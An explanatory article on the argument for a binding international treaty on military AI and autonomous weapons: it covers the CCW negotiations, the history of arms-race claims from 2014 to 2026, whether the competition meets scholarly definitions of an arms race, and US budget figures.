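# The case for an international treaty on military artificial intelligence as an answer to an AI arms race

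## What military AI is and what kind of treaty is being asked for

The case for an international treaty on military artificial intelligence is the argument that states are racing to arm themselves with AI, that the race endangers everyone in it, and that only binding law can limit it. Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing one part of the subject, weapons that select their own targets, without agreeing on a treaty. In November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to draft an "instrument" and left open whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Negotiators distinguish between drones, "killer robots" and AI, which public debate tends to treat as the same thing, and much of the argument depends on where the boundaries lie.

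### Military AI, autonomous weapons and drones

Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. *Frequently asked questions*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, covers uses from autonomous weapons and cyber operations to surveillance, intelligence analysis and logistics. Much of this does not involve firing weapons. One example is a program that forecasts when a truck will need a new gearbox. Another, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *What are LAWS?*, is a computer vision system that points out notable objects to its human operator but cannot act on them itself.

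An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how this works. Sensors measure features such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. The system compares the readings with a stored "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it should hit, and attacks when they match. The user chooses the weapon and where and when to activate it, but does not choose the specific object that triggers an attack and cannot know exactly when or where the attack will happen.

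The clearest example is the close-in defence gun on a warship. The crew switches it on when they expect an attack, and it detects and fires at incoming missiles. A sailor watches and can call it off. According to the ICRC, armed forces likewise use most autonomous weapons now in service against missiles, radars or ships, where there are no civilians, and supervise them in real time. Landmines also fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, though a crude one, and armies have used them with far less restraint.

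The ICRC notes in a longer guide that mines contain no AI and that air-defence systems generally run on simple software that follows written rules. It worries most about the newer practice of adding machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from patterns in data, because a commander may then be unable to predict what the weapon will do. AI does not make a weapon autonomous if it only steers the weapon or keeps it locked on to a target that a person has already picked. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore be much narrower than a treaty on military AI, though wider in one respect, since it could cover weapons that contain no AI. UN talks use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, but states have still not agreed on a definition.

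A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. For example, a program might search drone footage and intercepted signals and mark a building as a probable command post. An officer then looks at the evidence and decides whether to order a strike. Because a person makes that decision, the ICRC does not count the software as an autonomous weapon system. It also sees possible benefits, since such software could gather information on where civilians are or suggest a method of attack likely to harm fewer of them. The main weakness is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust what a machine recommends, especially under time pressure. An officer who approves every suggestion without checking it is formally the decision-maker but contributes very little judgement. The ICRC has written separate recommendations for these systems and leaves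 them out of its proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This limits what such a treaty could do about an "AI arms race", since a state could greatly speed up its targeting without fielding a weapon the treaty covers.

Remotely piloted drones are a separate category from autonomous weapons. The MQ-9 Reaper, which the British and American air forces have flown, carries bombs and missiles and has no one on board, but a crew on the ground flies it and decides when to fire. People often confuse the two categories. For example, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a UN News report, carried a photograph of a Reaper.

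Some drones are on the boundary between remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* describes the loitering munition, a flying bomb that waits in the air over an area until it strikes. In some cases an operator on the ground locates the target, and in others onboard sensors do. The weapon is remotely controlled if the operator chooses the target and autonomous if the sensors do, though the difference may lie entirely in the software.

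### Treaties, protocols and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal obligations only for the states that join it. Diplomats often use the term "legally binding instrument", which covers treaties under any name. A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty. A state normally joins the parent treaty and then decides which of its protocols to accept. Soft law means declarations, principles and codes of conduct that states endorse without legal obligation, though a government that ignores them may face political consequences.

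The two can start out from the same place. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, recall that a UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms, which states had first envisaged as the negotiation of a binding instrument, ended in 2001 with a political framework instead. For AI in general, soft law has so far been the rule. International responses remain "overwhelmingly non-binding", in the words of the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*

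Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which limits how wars may be fought and protects civilians. The convention itself contains mostly general provisions. The actual prohibitions are in five protocols, which UNODA lists as follows:

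- fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body
- mines and booby traps
- incendiary weapons
- lasers that blind
- explosive remnants of war

States can choose which protocols of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to accept. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties (it now has 128), of which 119 had accepted the protocol on fragments and only 97 the one on explosive remnants. Any party may propose a new protocol, and most supporters of a treaty have been seeking one on autonomous weapons. They cite the blinding-laser protocol of 1995, because states agreed on it before anyone had used such lasers in war. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a CCW body open to all parties, has discussed autonomous weapons. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which are soft law. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that more than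 a decade of multilateral deliberation had produced limited progress.

### How one state can stop a decision

Part of the explanation is that the parties to the CCW decide by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman define as the absence of any formal objection. This is less demanding than unanimity, because a government can put its reservations about a text on the record and still let it pass. But if any one of the 128 parties objects, the decision fails. To create a protocol, the parties have to agree to negotiate, then agree on the wording, then agree to adopt the result, and a single objection can block any of these steps.

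One country's objection can block formal work even earlier. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the parties could hold their annual meeting in November 2024 only informally, because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the others restricted the participation of observers. At the 2021 review conference, a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

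Consensus in the CCW is more of a habit than a written rule. In the IFSH policy brief *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), the political scientist Elvira Rosert traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention requires parties to adopt later protocols in the same manner as the original, so adoption without a vote became the standard procedure. In 1995 the UN's lawyers advised that this kind of failure to decide created no rule for the future and that the conference was free to choose another method. Rosert proposed that the parties aim for consensus and decide by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach it, but they have kept consensus.

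Many governments defend the practice of deciding by consensus. They hold that rules on security are worth little unless the states with the weapons accept them, and consensus has kept those states in the talks, including some that see no need for new rules. Ebo and Prizeman accept this but also point to the drawbacks. When CCW talks stalled on anti-personnel landmines, and later on cluster munitions, supporters of a ban left and wrote their own treaties through the Ottawa and Oslo processes. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, at the final negotiating conference in 2013. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where it passed by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. A single state that blocks a protocol inside the CCW therefore cannot prevent other states from making a treaty elsewhere. But those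 states risk losing the participation of the ones that objected, which may be most of the point of a treaty against an arms race.

### The argument and the people who make it

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. States are racing one another to arm themselves with AI.
2. The race is dangerous for all of them, including whoever is ahead.
3. Existing law does not contain it.
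4. Voluntary rules will not contain it either.
5. A binding treaty could.

A person can accept some steps of the argument and reject others. In an arms race, each side builds up its arms because of what the other does or is expected to do, so heavy spending on military AI does not by itself prove that there is a race. A race also need not be bad for everybody. If only the loser suffered, the leading state would have every reason to continue and none to sign a treaty, so the argument requires the danger to be shared. Russia and the United States, both military powers, dispute the legal steps. JURIST reported that at the November 2026 conference Russia contended that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, while the United States favoured voluntary norms. A person could also accept every step but the last and doubt that a treaty would change what the strongest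 armies do.

The best-known advocates are António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. They issued their first joint appeal on 5 October 2023 (UNODA, *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee*, 2023). In it, they asked governments to open negotiations on a binding instrument and to finish them by 2026 (ICRC, *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*). They wanted the instrument to prohibit some autonomous weapons, above all those that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest.

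Their reasons in 2023 were mainly humanitarian and moral. They called the issue an "urgent humanitarian priority" and said that autonomous targeting of humans by machines crosses a moral line. They also made the legal argument that, without a specific agreement, states can interpret the general rules of IHL differently. They warned that such weapons could increase international tension and make war easier to start by making it look less risky, but they did not mention an arms race.

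By 2026 the arms race had become part of the written case for a treaty. In June the ICRC published *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a short advocacy paper meant to win governments over before the November conference. It opens with the growing number of armed conflicts and "an arms race to develop and deploy new technologies of warfare", and says that together they are accelerating the spread of autonomous weapons. The paper includes most of the five premises. It accepts that IHL already restricts these weapons but denies that it "provides all the answers", and it cites the blinding-laser protocol as evidence that early bans work. It does not argue against voluntary rules as such. It gives no evidence for the arms race, neither spending figures nor an example of one state building something because a rival had. That is unsurprising in a short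 paper for diplomats, but evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, this time saying, in the text that the ICRC published, that "a race towards greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway" and that the gap between what the technology can do and what the rules restrain had widened since 2023. They urged states to use the November conference to move to negotiations. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not confirmed any use of such weapons on the battlefield, but the ICRC's June paper called autonomous weapons "already a reality". The two texts were probably referring to different weapons. The ICRC's definition includes mines and ships' missile defences, which have been in service for decades, while "killer robots" in news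 reports usually refers to newer machines that hunt people.

In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric said that the "fundamental concerns remain unchanged" but that the risk had grown. Their main reason for acting was still the objection to letting sensor readings determine whether a person dies, which would apply even if states were not competing. The arms race explains why they want a treaty now, before the weapons spread too widely to control.

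## How the claim of an AI arms race arose after 2014

Warnings of a race to automate weapons predate the government programmes that people now cite as evidence of one. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI and robotics, was warning as early as 2007 of an arms race among technologically advanced nations to develop autonomous submarines and other weapons, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence arms race*. In 2009, he and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for an international agreement.

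Human Rights Watch and several other non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. They wanted a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them. They argued mainly from the danger to civilians and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the case for a treaty did not yet depend much on an arms race. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states for a moratorium. Heyns reported to the UN Human Rights Council as an independent expert and did not speak for it, though the World Economic Forum (2016) later credited the request to the council. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject, and *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016) dates its rise on the UN's agenda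 to that year.

### The Third Offset Strategy

On 15 November 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for new military technology, soon called the Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon usage, to offset is to make up for an opponent's greater numbers with better technology. The United States had done this twice against the Soviet Union, with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s, but other countries had since acquired both. Hagel warned that "enduring and emerging powers" were challenging the world order that American leadership had helped to build, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014).

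Hagel's list of priorities did not mention AI, although later accounts often treat this speech as the start of an American drive for military AI. His priorities were "robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data, and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing". Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) interpreted "autonomous systems" as machines that might ultimately decide whether to kill people. It also quoted Shawn Brimley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on Robert Work, the deputy secretary whom Hagel had put in charge of the initiative: "Bob intends to move the Pentagon firmly into the robotic age." Ben Fitzgerald, a former colleague of Work's at CNAS, wondered whether the initiative would go beyond talking points.

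AI moved to the centre a year later. In the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), Work explained that the strategy was meant to deter Russia and China. He added that members of a Pentagon advisory board believed AI and autonomy had reached an "inflection point", though they could not prove it. On 14 December 2015 Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, listed five components:

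- machines that learn, for tasks such as missile and cyber defence where people react too slowly
- software that helps commanders make decisions
- equipment that assists soldiers, such as wearable electronics
- crewed and uncrewed systems that fight together
- "semi-autonomous" weapons, linked by a network and hardened against jamming

A few minutes later he shortened the last item to "autonomous weapons". He also said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks at machine speed.

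Work's main reason for this was that at least two large states were spending heavily to match American guided weapons. His second was that fourteen years of war in the Middle East had slowed the Pentagon's response. Later in the speech, he said that China was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy" and that Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had predicted a fully robotic unit that could fight on its own.

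Defense One (2015) reported Work's speech as the Pentagon "rushing to keep up" with Russia and China. This gets the emphasis wrong, because Work thought the United States was starting with an advantage and said he did not mind others following so long as it led. But he doubted that any lead would last, since commercial companies were driving AI and everyone could buy it. He also expected a budget of $12–15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017) misreported as money for AI and autonomous weaponry.

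Work's speech is good early evidence that the US government saw itself in a competition, since as a senior official he cited rivals' activity as a reason for his own programme. It is weaker evidence of a race in AI specifically, because the threat he described at length was long-range missiles and his evidence about Russian robots was one general's forecast. He proposed deterrence as the remedy, while the call for rules came from scientists.

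### The open letter of 2015

Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, had the idea for an open letter on AI weapons, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented it on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, helped to organise it. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories. By January 2016 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others. The signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which helps to explain the press coverage.

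The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is only a few paragraphs long. The argument goes as follows:

1. Armed forces could field autonomous weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no costly or rare materials, so every significant power will be able to mass-produce them. They will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
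4. They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group.
5. A race would therefore not benefit humanity, and a ban should prevent it.

The signatories were thus worried less about a war between the racing powers than about who would get the weapons afterwards. In Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015), one of the letter's drafters said that anyone could already fit a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun, but that the result would be crude and not very effective against heavier weapons. The drafter likened the difference between this device and a more developed weapon to that between an early Pentagon experiment with a self-driving vehicle and Google's car. If that is right, the danger comes from years of investment by states, which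 would turn a hobbyist's device into a reliable product.

The third step also complicates the fifth, because a weapon that any state can build cheaply from ordinary parts is hard to deny to a state that ignores the ban. The signatories pointed to the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had supported, and to treaties on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space. Those examples show that scientists can help bring about a ban, but they offer less guidance on enforcing one when the materials are easy to buy.

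The letter's signatories wrote that the question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", without defining "offensive" or "meaningful human control". They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones from the ban, and thought AI could make battlefields safer for civilians. People often wrongly summarise the letter as a warning that an AI arms race had begun, or as a demand to keep AI out of the military. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) repeated that he did not want to ban all military AI, and gave better detection of surprise attacks as a use that could be beneficial.

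Campaigners could now add an international security argument to their humanitarian one. A week after the letter, Scientific American's essay *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* combined the warning about an arms race with the campaign's request for treaty talks. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* connected the warning to Pentagon policy. It observed that Americans were promoting autonomous weapons as the answer to China and Russia, and described the weapons as the "point of departure" for a race that endangered everyone.

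### Geist's reply and China's paper

Edward Geist, a policy researcher, thought the campaign to ban autonomous weapons came too late. In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Geist (2016) argued that the race was "already well under way" because AI research and defence had been connected throughout the field's history. He also objected that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover some of the riskiest military uses of AI, because they do not select or attack targets.

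Geist wanted AI researchers to prepare the ground for future arms control agreements, although he is sometimes cited as an opponent of arms control, a reading that his subtitle, *We must manage it instead*, may encourage. He thought researchers should develop a "security culture", watch for new weapons applications and take part in Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. His point about scope has held up well. His evidence that a race had begun is more doubtful. A long history of military funding shows that armed forces want AI, but a country with no rivals might want it too.

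Governments created the Group of Governmental Experts at the CCW's review conference in Geneva that December, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017), a record kept by the campaign's coordinator. Every country that spoke about the group supported it except Russia, which called it "premature". Russia abstained, and its delegate said that his country traditionally did not block arms control discussions unless they directly undermined its defence capacity. Five more states endorsed a ban that week, bringing the total to 19.

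China submitted *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) to the same conference. Later writers fairly cite it as the moment when a permanent member of the Security Council questioned whether existing law was adequate, but they leave out that the delegation also said IHL should "in principle" govern the use of LAWS. The delegation doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, denied that they could judge whether civilian harm was proportionate to a military gain, and foresaw difficulty in holding anyone accountable. States already review new weapons for legality, but China pointed out that the reviews vary from country to country and bind nobody.

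China therefore supported a binding protocol, modelled on the one for blinding lasers, on "issues related to the use of LAWS". A protocol limited to use would not necessarily stop states from developing or stockpiling the weapons, as they do in an arms race. The delegation also dismissed "meaningful human control", the standard in the 2015 letter, as too vague. It warned that LAWS would make wars cheaper and more frequent. It attributed the new weapons to continued advances in AI, without mentioning an arms race or blaming a rival.

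### Four events in 2017

Most histories of the AI arms race emphasize 2017. On 26 April of that year, Work signed the memo that created Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. He wrote that the Pentagon had to adopt AI faster to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors, but the first task he set was to meet an immediate need in the campaign against the Islamic State. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and he wanted software that would pick out objects of interest. Maven therefore began as a tool for intelligence analysis, and the people using it still decided what to attack, which closely fits Geist's objection.

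In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called AI a new focus of international competition and said the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for increasing their competitiveness and protecting their security. So China, too, gave other countries' plans as a reason for its own. Analysts have added a reason that the plan does not mention, the victories of AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, over the world's best Go players. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, called them China's "Sputnik moment".

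The plan set a goal of becoming the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, or a "major" one, depending on the translation. English-language accounts often reduce the plan to an ambition to dominate AI by that year, but most of it deals with industry, research, education and public services. Its military section directs officials to integrate civilian and military work and to bring AI into command decisions, wargames and defence equipment. The plan also promises more international cooperation on AI laws and rules, but does not propose an arms control agreement.

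The next month, on 21 August, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries sent an open letter to the parties to the CCW. Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The new Group of Governmental Experts had been due to meet for the first time that day, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because several states had not paid their contributions. The founders asked governments to find means of preventing an arms race in autonomous weapons, protecting civilians from their misuse and avoiding their destabilising effects. A treaty could do this, but the founders left the choice of means to the diplomats. They did not use the word "ban", although newspapers reported that they were demanding one.

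Vladimir Putin supplied the best-known quotation on 1 September 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren at a televised lesson in Yaroslavl that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credited him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

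Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took Putin to mean that control of AI will be crucial to global power. According to GantNews, Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia led it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. He also predicted, according to SBS's agency report *Putin* (2017), that drones will fight future wars and that the side whose drones are destroyed will have to surrender.

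The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) records Putin's prepared opening, which does not include his sentence on AI. In it, he told the pupils that some countries had larger populations and better technology, and that Russia needed to make new advances to keep its sovereignty. He said he meant "competitors", not enemies. The AI remark is therefore evidence of how much Putin thought was at stake. He announced no weapons programme, and neither he nor the pupils discussed a treaty in the passages the press reported.

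### The official language of rivalry by 2026

Russia has continued to stress sovereignty. In 2024 Putin said that AI "is impossible to ban" and that Russia must develop its own. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reported that the government quickly put both remarks into a school lesson. China's diplomats use milder terms. In a paper for the CCW, China (2025) spoke of "AI for good" and said that military AI should contribute to peace and comply with IHL. Because China wrote the paper for a disarmament meeting, it is weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces are building.

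The United States now openly uses the word "race". On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, issued three memos on AI and data, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* dates the AI strategy 12 January, but the memo itself is dated 9 January.

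In the strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", redesigning tactics and procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first written. He set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. One develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. New models are to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and a board can waive internal rules that cause delays, unless the law requires them.

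Hegseth mentioned "adversaries" and an American lead over them but named no country, although summaries tend to present the strategy as a reply to China. He wrote that the race was "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's own private sector. The full phrase "AI arms race" occurs once, in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace. The strategy is weaker evidence that states are arming because of one another than its tone suggests, because much of what Hegseth described is a military trying to keep up with its own country's technology companies.

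The tone still affects policy. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", but in AI research it means getting a system to do what its designers intend. On that reading, he was accepting a less reliable system in order to have it sooner. The scientists of 2015 had cited the prospect of a race as a reason not to start one, while Hegseth took the race as given and argued for moving faster because of it.

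Others in Washington have adopted similar language. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls its own success essential to "air and space dominance". In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano thought the new policy would shift decision-making authority within the armed forces as well as speed up purchasing. Quaranto, who favours alternatives to the race, reports that many American national security elites believe it "must be won". Hegseth's memo proposes no limits for rivals to agree on, and the only diplomacy he mentions is with allies and partners.

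## Whether the competition is really an arms race

Officials and campaigners who warn of an AI arms race rarely explain what would count as one, but scholars of international relations use the term more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this definition, two or more states are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not because of unrelated domestic pressures. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and each state's defence policy must depend heavily on that of its rivals.

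Wallace thought military spending normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10%, and sometimes 20 to 25%, in an arms race. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but they commonly look for an unusually rapid build-up. The classic cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

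Much of what people call an AI arms race does not fit this definition. Wallace did not count the routine replacement of old military equipment as racing, even when a government had a particular rival in mind, unless spending also grew abnormally fast. *AI and Arms Races*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that companies compete over AI for profit, that the leading firms are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. The boundary between commercial and military competition has become less clear since the Pentagon began giving its staff commercial AI models, but a company that sells to an army is still mainly competing with other companies.

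There is also a contest, mainly between the United States and China, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is unsuited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. A country could lead in AGI without fielding any autonomous weapons, so a treaty on those weapons would do little to limit this contest.

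### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, used a pair of equations to describe how rivalry can turn into a race. Let x be one state's stock of arms and y its rival's. The first state's stock then changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The last term, g, is any push to arm that does not depend on the rival's stock, such as an old grievance or an eager industry. The rival follows the same equation with x and y swapped.

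Suppose the two states are identical, with a = 0.3 and g = 10. Since x and y are then equal, the equation reduces to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. If k = 0.2, the stock grows at a rate of 10 − 0.1x, which falls to zero when x reaches 100, and both states stop there. If k = 0.4, the rate is 10 + 0.1x. This never falls to zero, so both states go on building, and faster every year. In general, two identical states settle if k is smaller than a and never settle if it is larger. Starting from nothing, each state's stock would grow as follows:

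| Years | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 65 |
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
| 20 | 86 | 639 |
| 40 | 98 | 5,360 |

After one year the two cases are almost the same, so an observer who saw only the early figures could not tell whether a build-up would level off or become a runaway race. This is a problem for anyone judging military AI today. Even when a build-up levels off, rivalry makes it larger. Both states stop at 100, instead of the roughly 33 they would reach if neither reacted to the other (k = 0).

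The model is crude. Nobody can measure k directly, and governments plan ahead instead of responding mechanically to a rival's stock. But it separates two explanations of the same build-up. If states are buying AI because it is becoming cheap and useful, g is large, and they would buy it even without rivals. If they are buying it because of one another, k is large. Only the second case is a race in Wallace's sense, and total spending is not enough to tell the two apart.

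### Scharre's and Roff's objections

Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, accepted that the United States and China arguably meet some of Wallace's conditions, since they have comparable capabilities and shape their defence policies around each other. But he thought military spending on AI was too low to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private companies spent far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

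This argument is incomplete because Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, whereas Scharre's figure shows how large it was in a single year. The figure rules out a general arms race driven by AI, since doubling an item that makes up 0.7% of a budget raises the total by less than 1%. It does not rule out a race in AI alone. Britain and Germany raced in warships, not in every kind of weapon, so growth within one class of arms may be a better measure.

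Spending is also a poor guide to a buildup of cheap weapons. The US Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or about $2,900 each, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. An army could multiply its drones many times over without noticeably changing a trillion-dollar budget, and software costs even less to copy.

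Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, had objected to comparing AI competition to an arms race two years before Scharre, in an essay called *The frame problem*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) published it in an issue on global competition in AI. The editors explained that AI is many technologies, used to classify, optimise and predict, and that most of these uses are probably not military. On this view, states have no single object like the nuclear bomb to race towards. Roff thought the language of an arms race was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. Scharre took up the argument and likened AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine.

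Roff's objection is a good reason not to speak of a race "for AI", but it is less persuasive against the claim that states are racing to build particular weapons that use AI. Steam power was also a general-purpose technology, yet Britain and Germany raced to build steam-driven battleships.

Neither writer thought the competition was harmless. Scharre preferred to call it a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen at any level of spending.

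### What the American budgets buy

Pentagon requests have grown a great deal since Scharre wrote. The fiscal year 2026 figures below come from DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* and CDO Magazine (2025). The 2027 figures come from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) and *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

| Request | Amount | What it covers |
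|---|---|---|
| 2026: autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | Mainly drones; $1.2 billion for software and integration |
| 2026: defences against drones | $3.1 billion | Anti-drone weapons and sensors |
| 2026: AI and automation | $0.2 billion | AI |
| 2027: "Drone Dominance" | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against them, and logistics; $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together |
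| 2027: other autonomous and remotely operated systems | $20.6 billion | Drones and defences against them |
| 2027: computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion | AI |
| 2027: "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion | AI, with the details classified |
| 2027: extra money for the projects in Hegseth's AI strategy | $0.5 billion | AI |

The drone figures are a poor measure of spending on AI. CDO Magazine called the $13.4 billion for 2026 a record investment in "artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy", but $9.4 billion of it was for aircraft, and the total includes machines that people fly by remote control. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money so scattered that even the Pentagon would have trouble managing it as one portfolio.

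The AI items for 2027 add up to $48.9 billion, about 3.4% of the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon requested. MeriTalk gives a higher total of $58.5 billion, which adds systems for joint command, including the software that grew out of Project Maven. The lower figure is nearly ten times the sum in Scharre's article, but the comparison is rough because that sum was Bloomberg Government's estimate of research across the whole department. In a later interview, summarised by Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the defence budget and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use the technology best. The 2027 request would make his percentage out of date, but it fits his description fairly well, because $46 billion of the AI money is for computing power, from regional data centres to portable units for troops in the field, which a treaty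 on autonomous weapons would not restrict.

The Pentagon's requested increase for drones is smaller than the headlines suggested. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that would run the programme, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) put the rise at 24,070%. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described it as the largest one-year increase for any defence programme. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned efforts under one heading for the first time, and that the office could take up to five years to spend the money.

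DefenseScoop (2026) made a fairer comparison, using the requests for drones and anti-drone defences across the armed forces. The Pentagon asked for $74.2 billion for 2027, four and a half times the $16.5 billion it requested for 2026. If the office spread its $53.6 billion evenly over five years, the total for the first year would be about $31 billion, still nearly double the 2026 request and well above Wallace's threshold.

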